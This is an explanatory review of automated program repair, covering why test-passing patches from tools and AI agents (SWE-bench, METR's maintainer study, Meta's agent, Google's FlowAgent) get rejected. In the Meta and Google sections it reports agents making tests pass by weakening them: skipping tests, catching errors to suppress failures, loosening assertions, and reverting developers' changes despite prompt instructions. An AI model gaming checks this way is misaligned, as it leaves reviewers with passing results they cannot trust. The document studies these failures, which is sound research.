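# Code patches that pass their tests but that reviewers do not want

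## What does passing the tests leave out?

Automated program repair tools write fixes for software bugs. The field took shape after 2009, when a system called GenProg began producing fixes by trial and error. Today the tool is usually a language model agent that opens files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has a fix to propose. Both generations of tool accept a fix mainly because it passes the project's tests. But the programmers who maintain a codebase turn down working fixes that rely on a library the project has abandoned, clash with the style of the surrounding code, or alter code nobody asked to change.

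### How a bug comes to count as fixed

A patch is a proposed set of changes to source code, made up of lines to delete and lines to add. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, programmers submit a patch as a pull request. Meta's engineers call a patch a diff. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. In code review, another programmer reads the patch before it enters the codebase and accepts it, asks for changes or refuses it. A person with the authority to approve patches is called a maintainer or, at Google, a code owner.

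Two kinds of test check a bug fix. A fail-to-pass test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. A pass-to-pass test passed before the patch and must still pass after it, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The name fail-to-pass comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of repair tasks from GitHub. *SWE-bench* took fixes that maintainers had already merged and ran each fix's tests without and then with the rest of the fix. It kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applies the same check and repeats the runs several times, because some tests pass or fail at random. The human fix behind each task is called the reference patch.

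*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair agent used at Meta. A bot detects a failing test and searches recent changes for the one that broke it. The agent then receives the error message and the sequence of function calls that led to the failure. At each step, a language model writes brief reasoning and picks one of 15 actions, such as searching the code, opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The result becomes input to the next step. After an edit, static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, report mistakes. Once the tests pass, another language model screens the patch, and an engineer reviews it if it passes that screening.

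A passing patch passes every test used to grade it, whether or not it is correct. Older papers call such a patch plausible. An acceptable patch is one that the maintainers would merge.

### One bug, four patches

The following case is invented. A function asks a server for a user's record and returns the user's name:

```python
def fetch_name(user_id, timeout=10):
    reply = http.get(f"/users/{user_id}", timeout=timeout)
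    return parse(reply.body)["name"]
```

Sometimes the server sends an empty reply, so `parse` has nothing to work on and the program crashes. A maintainer writes a test in which a stand-in server always sends an empty reply and the function must return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Four repair tools each submit a patch, and all four patches pass this test and every other test in the project.

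One tool adds a guard, a check that stops the code from going on with bad input:

```python
    if not reply.body:
        return None
```

A reviewer might ask whether the rest of the program handles a missing name, but there is little else to discuss. We will call this the bare guard.

The old-library patch also checks for an empty reply, but then asks the server again through a library called `oldhttp`, and returns `None` only if that reply is empty too. The project moved off this legacy library two years ago, but it still works and remains installed because one neglected module needs it. The reviewer would object that the patch adds more code to rewrite before anybody can remove `oldhttp`, and that requests through it skip the logging the team built around its replacement. The test checks only that the patch returns `None`, not which library made the request.

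In the reformatting patch, the two-line guard sits among sixty other altered lines. The tool has renamed `reply` to `serverResponseObject` throughout the file, although the project uses lower-case names with underscores, and has rewrapped the long lines. The reviewer has to read sixty lines to find the two that matter, and colleagues with unfinished work in the same file will have to resolve conflicts. Variable names don't affect what this function computes, so no test of its results could distinguish this patch from the guard alone. Style drift is a departure from the naming, layout, idioms and structure of the surrounding code.

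The timeout patch adds the guard and changes `timeout=10` to `timeout=60`. When the server is down, every part of the program that relies on the default will now hang for up to a minute instead of ten seconds. The stand-in server in the test answers at once, so the test never triggers the timeout. An unwanted change is an edit like this one, which the task did not need and the reviewer did not ask for. Most of the sixty lines in the reformatting patch are unwanted changes too.

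A linter, which automatically scans code for violations of written rules, could catch some problems that tests miss, such as the use of `oldhttp` or names that break the convention. Meta's agent gets feedback from such tools. But someone has to write each rule first, and much of what reviewers know about their own project is not in any rule.

### Wrong, or only unwelcome

A patch that passes its tests can disappoint reviewers in two ways, which discussions often fail to distinguish. It can be wrong, meaning that the program behaves incorrectly on some input, or it can work and still be unwelcome.

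Better test suites can catch incorrect patches, but they do next to nothing about correct patches that reviewers don't want. Suppose a patch made `fetch_name` return `None` for every user. It would pass the empty-reply test, and it would pass the whole suite if no other test covered the function. Adding a test with an ordinary user would expose the fault. The reformatting patch would still pass however many tests were added, because its code does what it should.

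Passing the tests does not even establish that a patch is correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a fail-to-pass test may cover just one example of what the software should do, and that a test can run a line of code without checking its effect. Tests can also reject a correct fix, for example when they expect the exact error message in the reference patch and the fix words it differently. The reference patch cannot define correctness either, because a correct fix may differ from it. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developers' own, including some that changed the code in entirely different places.

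The timeout patch is a borderline case. If the project has documented a promise to answer within fifteen seconds, the patch is wrong, and a test with a slow server would show it. If nobody wrote down such a promise, ten seconds was only a habit, and the reviewer is objecting to an edit that nobody requested. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a real borderline case. An agent's patch to a compiler passed its tests because a fallback inside one function happened to catch the error. But the patch broke an interface specified in the written requirements and deleted code that later work on the compiler would need. The patch is wrong according to the requirements, though a reviewer who had only the tests might call it merely short-sighted.

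Sometimes there is no right answer about which of two passing patches is better. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, imagines two fixes for one bug. One runs a function when `x==2`, and the other runs it when `x<=2`. Both pass all the tests, and neither the tests nor the specification covers values below 2. Some engineers prefer `x==2` because it changes as little as possible. Others prefer `x<=2` because they see 2 as a likely boundary and find a rule with a single exceptional point odd. Monperrus's own research group could not agree. Anyone who asks people to rank patches should therefore let them answer that neither is better.

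### What the early repair studies found

GenProg mutated a program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the code. It kept the variants that passed more tests and repeated the process until one passed them all or time ran out. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied how those fixes behave outside the tests that guided them. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from a beginners' C course, each with two independent test suites. GenProg used the instructor's suite to search for a patch, and the researchers held back the other. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a solution that works on its training examples but fails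 on new ones. Patches generated with less thorough test suites overfitted more. The students' fixes to their own programs also overfitted.

The results on larger programs were worse. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 55 bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed. For 37 of them, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite, because some test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code. Qi and colleagues counted only 2 of the 105 bugs as correctly fixed. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on those bugs, it produced no patches, so the stronger tests kept out wrong patches but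 did not help the tool find correct ones. These figures come from GenProg and similar tools, and Wu and colleagues caution against applying figures from such search tools to language models.

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) showed programmers 50-line extracts of C code and asked the kind of question that comes up in maintenance, such as what value a variable has on a given line. They kept the answers of the 102 participants who met an accuracy threshold. Compared with the original buggy code, participants took 20.9% longer to answer correctly on code with a human patch that had lasted, and 10.6% less time on code with a GenProg patch and automatically generated comments. Without the comments, GenProg's patches were slightly less maintainable than the human ones.

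Qi and colleagues questioned the value of asking whether people understand a patch if this does not reveal that the patch is wrong. They also noted that most of GenProg's patches simply removed code, and shorter code is easier to read.

One pair of patches in the study bears them out. Both addressed a bug in the PHP interpreter, and both passed the bug's own test and 8,471 others. The human patch removed three lines. GenProg's patch changed a different function, one that trims strings, and left behind a loop that no longer did anything. Fry and colleagues treated the two patches as functionally equivalent but thought the dead loop might confuse later maintainers. However, GenProg's patch appears to be incorrect as well as untidy. On a plain reading of the code, it cuts one character from every string, even when there is nothing to trim. According to Wu and colleagues, the PHP test setup in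 the GenProg experiments used the patched interpreter to help determine its own test results, which may be why the patch passed.

In *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013) studied how acceptable people found the patches made by their tool, PAR. It applied ten templates, such as "add a check that this object exists", drawn from more than 60,000 human patches. For five bugs that both PAR and GenProg had patched, 17 students and 68 developers ranked three anonymous patches: one from each tool and one from a human. All the patches passed the tests, but the developers gave GenProg's an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, compared with 1.81 for the human patches and 1.82 for PAR's.

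It is less clear what the developers were ranking. One of the bugs was a crash in Rhino, another interpreter, when the program looked up an item beyond the end of a list. GenProg's patch removed the lookup and used a default value. Kim and colleagues call that patch nonsensical and say that developers would not accept it, yet the developers in their study ranked it above PAR's, at 2.00 against 2.40. Monperrus argued that the raters could judge little beyond whether a patch looked good, because none of them worked on the software and it is hard to understand a bug in unfamiliar code. He added that a patch's appearance matters if people will have to maintain it, but not if it is a temporary fix to keep a running program from crashing.

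### Why reviewers turn patches down

Reviewers with a stake in the code provide better evidence. In *Writing Acceptable Patches* (2014), Tao, Han and Kim read the review comments on 300 patches to find out why reviewers at Eclipse and Mozilla, two large open-source projects, had explicitly rejected them. People wrote these patches, so the study shows what reviewers objected to before repair agents existed.

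| Reason for rejection | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Suboptimal solution | 24.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 22.3% |
| Unnecessary changes | 11.9% |
| Breach of coding style | 9.7% |
| Bad naming | 6.3% |
| Inconsistent or misleading documentation | 6.1% |
| Missing documentation | 5.7% |
| Test failures | 5.5% |
| New bugs | 4.1% |
| Compilation errors | 1.9% |
| Duplication | 1.6% |
| Patch too large | 0.3% |

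Incomplete fixes, test failures, new bugs and compilation errors make up about a third of the reasons for rejection. The other two thirds mostly concern patches that may well have worked. The most common complaint, a "suboptimal solution", often meant that the reviewer knew a simpler or more efficient way to fix the bug. Tao and colleagues suggest that test failures are rare in the table partly because programmers usually run the tests before submitting a patch. A repair agent that proposes only passing patches has also ruled out test failures before review, so its reviewers would reject patches for the other reasons in the table.

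Tao and colleagues also surveyed 246 Eclipse and Mozilla developers about how much each reason matters. The developers gave less weight to style and naming than to bugs or failing tests. The size of a patch hardly mattered in itself, but unnecessary changes mattered significantly more. One respondent explained that a large patch is no problem if it has to be large. The survey and earlier research also added reasons not found in the 300 patches, such as the misuse of deprecated libraries, which their maintainers advise against using in new code.

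### Meta's statement of the problem

Maddila and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an automatically generated patch may fix the failing test and still not match what engineers want. It may use legacy libraries or include "additional stylistic changes human engineers do not like to see in their code". Tao's catalogue already contained both complaints, but Meta now had an agent sending such patches to its engineers and wanted to stop the unwelcome ones before anyone had to read them. For this it used a model judge, a language model that predicts whether an engineer would find a patch acceptable.

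Precision and recall describe how well any such screen works. Precision is the share of flagged patches that deserved a flag, and recall is the share of patches deserving a flag that the screen catches. In an invented batch of 100 passing patches, engineers would refuse 40. A judge flags 30 patches as unacceptable, and the engineers agree about 24 of them. Its precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and its recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The judge therefore passes 16 unacceptable patches on to reviewers and discards six acceptable ones.

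Precision and recall depend on which verdict they are calculated for, so a precision figure means little unless the verdict is specified. The same judge let through 70 patches, including 54 of the 60 that engineers would have accepted. Its precision for the verdict "acceptable" is therefore 77%, and its recall is 90%.

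## How many passing patches would maintainers merge?

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing patches written by AI agents between mid-2024 and late 2025. The paper is by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and draws on reviews by maintainers of three open-source projects. These maintainers refused a larger share of real passing patches than the 40 of 100 that engineers refused in the invented batch above.

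### How the reviews worked

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked partly to remove tests that would reject a valid fix. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

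Epoch AI, a research group, had generated the AI patches in earlier runs of five models: Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches and 47 reference patches, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one.

The benchmark's automated grader, which runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, had rejected 31 of the 296 patches. METR included those to find out whether the grader was rejecting good patches. The other 265 had passed: 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

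The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each refusal and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 32 (68%) of the 47 reference patches, though the projects had already merged all of them. They didn't think the rest were bad, since they rated the average reference patch about 90% of the way to mergeable. METR takes this to mean that the final decision to merge depends a good deal on personal judgment. If reviewers reject about a third of the patches that were actually merged, their raw acceptance rate will understate the quality of any author's work.

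METR therefore reports each acceptance rate as a percentage of the rate for reference patches. If a model attempts 100 tasks and produces 60 passing patches, of which maintainers accept 34, its raw rate is 34%, because METR counts the 40 failing patches as refusals. Maintainers accept 68% of reference patches, so the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automated grader accepts every reference patch, so its rate stays at 60%. The adjustment narrows the gap between grader and maintainers from 26 percentage points to 10.

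For the five real models, the adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points and the raw gap 34.9. Both gaps cover all tasks, including those on which the agent failed the tests, so neither is the share of passing patches that maintainers refused. Together they imply, roughly, that agents produced a passing patch on 58% of tasks and a patch that maintainers accepted on 23%. Maintainers accepted around four in ten passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten reference patches. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate for passing patches to almost six in ten, which leaves a refusal rate a little above 40% that METR loosely rounds to "roughly half". LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts refusals at between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which fits the raw figures.

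Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they reject reference patches, and that they never accept a bad one. The raw figure assumes that every rejection is deserved. The true rate probably lies between the raw and adjusted figures.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. That result is consistent with a true maintainer acceptance rate for such patches of anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be roughly 16 to 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

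The gap between maintainers' judgments and the grader's scores remained under a more lenient standard. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the reference patches met. The models' scores were still about half their grader scores. The gap also appeared in each project separately, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx after adjustment.

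METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's verdicts and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. These figures are less reliable than the gaps in the scores, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

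### Taste or plain error?

The maintainers could choose from three reasons for refusing a patch. "Code quality" covered verbose code and breaches of the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant the patch damaged something unrelated to the bug. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not fix the bug, or had bugs of its own, even though it passed the tests. A few refusals had no recorded reason.

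Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing patches that maintainers found did not work. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would look nearly equal on a leaderboard based on tests, with 61 and 60 passing patches, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

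The Decoder quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional faults. In a Hacker News thread that mustaphah (2026) started about the study, a commenter called kqr estimated from METR's chart that about a quarter of passing patches did not solve the problem. If maintainers refused about six in ten passing patches, that quarter would make up around 40% of refusals. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. Code quality would then account for somewhat more than half of the refusals, allowing for those without a recorded reason. These estimates are rough, but they are not far from Tao and colleagues' finding that functional faults made up about a third of the reasons for rejecting human patches.

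Ritter also thinks that the code-quality refusals partly reflect the maintainers' personal opinions. One of the reviews that METR published as an example objected to a code comment, and a reader in mustaphah's thread called the objection pedantic. Others defended the reviewer, and one argued that a comment that only repeats what the next line does gives later programmers two things to change instead of one. Opinion can't explain the whole gap, because the same four maintainers accepted reference patches much more often than AI patches.

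### What could shift the result

Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually get feedback and revise their patches, and the reference patches had already been through that process. METR therefore says that it is not comparing AI with humans under equal conditions. It also does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. METR does not dismiss benchmarks as a way to compare models, but it disputes the inference that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues.

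Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which can be reason enough to send a patch back in normal review, and it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind.

The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and linters on every submission, and the effect of this is harder to assess. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader, but they could not see the results. Without a linter's report, a reviewer might miss a style violation or reject a patch out of caution. The maintainers reviewed the reference patches under the same conditions, so the adjustment should remove part of the effect.

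The blinding may have failed for both kinds of patch. Maintainers could have recognised reference patches because that code was already in their projects, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap too wide. They could also have recognised AI patches by their style. One commenter on Hacker News noted that a reviewer in METR's published examples had complained of AI "slop" without being told the source.

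METR's calculation also assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. METR included the 31 failing patches to check this. They covered 27 bugs, and the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of those bugs. Correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the results. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be overly strict.

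The four maintainers may not be representative of maintainers in general. The five models passed the tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on all 500, so the tasks were not unusually hard. But maintainers of the other nine projects in the benchmark may be more or less demanding, and all twelve are Python projects.

A maintainer's approval does not prove that a patch works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. On the main workload, nine of them brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Some of the patches that METR's maintainers accepted may be wrong too, in which case the share of passing patches that are both correct and wanted is lower than the merge rate.

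### An earlier trial on larger tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported an earlier, smaller version of the experiment with 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Their patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the reference patches in the March study.

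An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood.

| Problem found | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
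| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Three of the four passing patches had linting, formatting or type errors, even though the agent had been instructed to run the project's linting steps. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the human authors had spent on the whole task.

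One of the passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The human author had written 26 tests for it. METR's reviewers judged that the agent's function behaved the same as the human one. But it was longer, checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily, and counted characters with new code although the project already had a function for that. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR put the repair time at 15 minutes.

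For another task, the agent wrote a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty slots and returned the list at the end, while the human version did neither. The tests didn't cover these differences, the instructions didn't make clear which behaviour was right, and the METR reviewer couldn't tell either.

The two studies are hard to compare, although zero out of four sounds much worse than the March result. In the pilot, METR's own staff reviewed the patches, knew that an AI had written them, and counted missing tests as a fault. Counting missing tests did not change the outcome, since each of the 15 patches had at least three of the five problems. The small sample matters more, because if maintainers accept four in ten passing patches, four refusals in a row will happen by chance about one time in eight. David Rein of METR advised readers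 not to take the pilot's absolute numbers too seriously.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models have replaced all five. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expected gaps of this size to close quickly because AI capabilities were growing fast.

It is unclear from the study whether the gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers is widening, and METR calls its evidence on the trend weak. The adjusted share of patches that maintainers accepted rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1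 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that merge rates did not rise at all from early 2025. The author left out one model at a time, fitted a curve to the other four and used it to predict the merge rate of the one left out. A flat line predicted best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single upward step and 0.0129 for a steady rise.

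These errors correspond to typical misses of about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, so the differences between them are small. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when there are so few points, because leaving out the first or last model forces the line to extrapolate. Five models are too few to establish or rule out a rise. Readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong, under *Are LLMs not getting better?*, objected that METR had mixed models of different tiers and that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were missing. Merge rates can also fail to show progress. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests.

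No repeat of the maintainer study with 2026 models has been found. METR's list of research publications up to July 2026 does not include one, but METR publishes shorter notes, such as the March study, separately.

The closest substitute uses software instead of maintainers to judge the patches. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The newer model solved 133 and the older one 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, neither of two programs that scan code for security, reliability and maintenance problems found a significant difference between the models' patches. A comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result.

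This might mean that newer models write working code more often, but that the code is otherwise no better. The scanners may also have missed differences. In most of the paired comparisons using one of them, CodeQL, the difference was exactly zero, which suggests that such tools find little to report in short patches. They also don't measure whether a maintainer would want the change, so they might well have scored the bare guard and the timeout patch from the earlier example the same.

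There are hints that the gap persists. In mustaphah's thread, a developer who builds evaluation tools reported that three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, had similar test scores on three open-source projects but differed widely in code quality and in how closely their patches matched the original human ones. *SWE-Gate* (2026) provides more systematic evidence by turning maintainers' review comments into extra tests. In one case, a patch provided the requested behaviour by changing a public interface, and the reviewer asked for a new optional parameter instead because the change would break other people's code. Many of the agents' repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed the ones derived from review comments. The extra tests don't cover objections that can't be written as tests, which include many of the complaints about style and readability that METR's maintainers raised.

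## What happens to automated fixes in working codebases?

METR paid its maintainers to look at every patch. When a repair tool is in daily use, its patches may not all be reviewed. A colleague may fix the bug first, the reviewer may have no time, or the programmer may use the idea but rewrite the code. The merge rate, the share of proposed patches that enter the codebase, therefore depends on these circumstances as well as on the quality of the patches.

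### Meta's repair agent

Maddila and colleagues report that Meta's repair agent published 1,589 patches for live test failures from February to April 2025. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them (a single comment counted as a review) and merged 405. The merge rate, which Meta calls the land rate, was 25.5% of all patches and 31.5% of reviewed ones. Some of the 304 unreviewed patches might have been good enough to merge.

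Maddila and colleagues also sorted 100 comments from engineers by theme:

| Theme | Comments |
|---|---|
| Someone had already fixed the test, or the test was unreliable | 47 |
| The fix was only partly right but still useful | 19 |
| The agent did not understand the production environment | 11 |
| Approval, thanks or surprise | 8 |
| The patch had no suitable reviewer | 6 |
| The agent changed the source code when the test was at fault | 6 |
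| The agent lacked tools such as linters and formatters | 3 |

The largest group has little to do with the agent's code. A second fix is useless, however good, if a colleague has already repaired the test. To address this, Meta reran each test before the agent started to confirm that it failed reliably, and withheld the agent's patch if an engineer had already attached one to the task.

The eleven comments about production are more worrying. One patch would have removed a flag that a running program still used.

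The partly correct fixes are hard to classify as successes or failures. Some engineers used the agent's patch to locate the error and then wrote the final version themselves. Others merged a fix they did not consider ideal because it improved on what they had. Whether a patch was merged is therefore not a reliable measure of how good or useful it was.

Maddila and colleagues justified their model judge by citing complaints about style and legacy libraries, but none of the themes in the engineers' comments concerns either. The three comments about linters and formatters come closest. The judge may have screened out patches with these problems before engineers saw them. But the comments were not a random sample, and engineers may have had more serious problems to complain about. Without a description of the discarded patches, it is hard to say how much the judge contributed.

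### Fixes that undo the change

Meta added another check because of the six comments about changing the wrong file. Suppose a colleague adds the guard to `fetch_name`, so that the function returns `None` when the server's reply is empty. An older test still checks for an error in that case, so it now fails. An agent can make the test pass by deleting the guard, but that brings the crash back, so the right fix is to update the test.

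Meta's agent kept changing the source code when engineers wanted the test updated instead. It either reversed the change that had broken the test or edited the source in some other way. Its developers had not anticipated this problem because their benchmark contained only failures that a human had fixed by editing source files.

The revert validator measures how closely the agent's patch reverses the change that broke the test, and rejects the patch if the similarity is high. Meta also added a setting that lets the agent edit some test files. Maddila and colleagues don't say how many patches the validator stopped or whether the merge rate rose afterwards. A validator of this kind will block some correct patches, because sometimes the earlier change was a mistake and undoing it is the best fix.

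Switching off part of a test can be correct too. One Meta engineer at first thought the agent was being "dumb" when it commented out a check. The engineer then saw that the agent was right, because an earlier change, made during an emergency, had deliberately disabled the function call being checked.

### Google's FlowAgent

FlowAgent reaches the programmer earlier than Meta's agent does, because it works on changes that have not yet entered Google's codebase. When a change breaks a test, FlowAgent looks for a fix and offers it to the person who wrote the change.

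Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, first tried FlowAgent on 195 failures from 37 teams. Three experienced developers judged 131 of the fixes (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. FlowAgent confirms that the tests pass before it offers a fix. If it did so in this trial, about a third of the patches that passed were judged not fully correct. The developers did not own the code, so they may have misjudged some of the fixes.

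Google then switched the agent on across the company in October 2025, and it posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers previewed a fix on 65,069 of these and applied one on 28,554, which is 44% of the changes with a preview and just under 10% of the total. Applying a fix is a smaller step than merging a patch, since the author can keep editing and a colleague still has to review the change.

Developers applied 10% of the fixes, far below the 67% that were correct in the trial. If that accuracy held in production, they applied at most about one in seven of the correct fixes. In most cases they never opened the fix, partly because of timing. Half of Google's developers edit their change again within 27 minutes of a failure, and a quarter do so within seven. FlowAgent typically takes about ten minutes, and it discarded fixes for another 126,310 changes because the author had already moved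 on. One developer told Ziftci and colleagues about a long, frustrating search for the cause of a failure, and saw the agent's correct fix only afterwards.

Ziftci and colleagues also examined fixes that developers had previewed and left alone. They give three examples:

- The agent added a line telling the test runner to skip the failing test, with a note to investigate later.
- The agent wrapped the check on a bill's total in a block that catches the error and carries on, so the test could no longer fail for that reason.
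- A test expected the program to have sent exactly two messages. After the developer's change, the correct number was three. The agent rewrote the check to accept any number greater than two.

The last fix is close to right and probably showed the developer where to look. But the new test would also accept thirty messages, so it would miss a bug that sends each message ten times.

All three fixes make a failing test pass by weakening it. SWE-bench grades patches with tests taken from the human fix, so an agent gains nothing by doing this there. At Google and Meta, the test itself is often out of date and the agent has to be free to edit it, which makes a passing result much weaker evidence about the quality of the patch.

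FlowAgent sometimes proposed undoing the developer's change as well, which annoyed several people who received these suggestions. Ziftci and colleagues write that it did so despite clear instructions in its prompt. But the prompt template printed in the paper does not forbid undoing the change or disabling tests, and it suggests updating the values that tests expect. Google is now adding a step that checks fixes for undone changes and disabled tests before a developer sees them.

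Ziftci and colleagues interviewed nine developers, several of whom said they sometimes previewed a FlowAgent fix and then typed their own version because the agent's did not quite match their coding style. Google's figures count these fixes as not applied, although the developer used the idea. This habit may help explain why developers applied 60% of the fixes they previewed in their code editor but only 38% of those they previewed in the code review tool, since fixes are easier to adjust in an editor. The nine had volunteered to talk, so their answers can't show how common the retyping is.

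### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Researchers outside these companies can study agents on GitHub. Their main source is AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents produced in the first seven months of 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars.

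*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests in this subset, with a rate of 84% for documentation but only 64% for bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports that, of 8,106 bug fixes, 65% had been merged, 26% had been closed without a merge, and 9% were still open.

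These rates are much higher than Meta's 25.5%, but they don't show that the agents are better. Meta's bot sent its patches to engineers who had not asked for them. On GitHub, many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project, as Farrag notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). That developer may have chosen a suitable task and checked the result before opening the pull request. Differences in use probably also explain some of the gap between agents, whose rates for bug fixes range from 82% for Codex to 42% for Copilot.

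Four teams read samples of rejected pull requests to find out what went wrong. Ehsani and colleagues took 600 of all kinds, and Alam and colleagues took 326 bug fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, took 306 bug fixes from every agent except Codex. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, took 109 pull requests of all kinds from each agent, plus 109 by people. Grouped under common headings, the reasons for rejecting the agents' work were:

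| Reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Alam and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to the code or the approach | 6% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Failed tests, builds or deployment | 17% | 23% | 7% | no such category |
| Another patch or solution took its place | 24% | 22% | 6% | 9% |
| Unwanted, low priority or out of date | 4% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
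| No response, or no reason given | 38% | 23% | 67% | 77% |
| Other | 12% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

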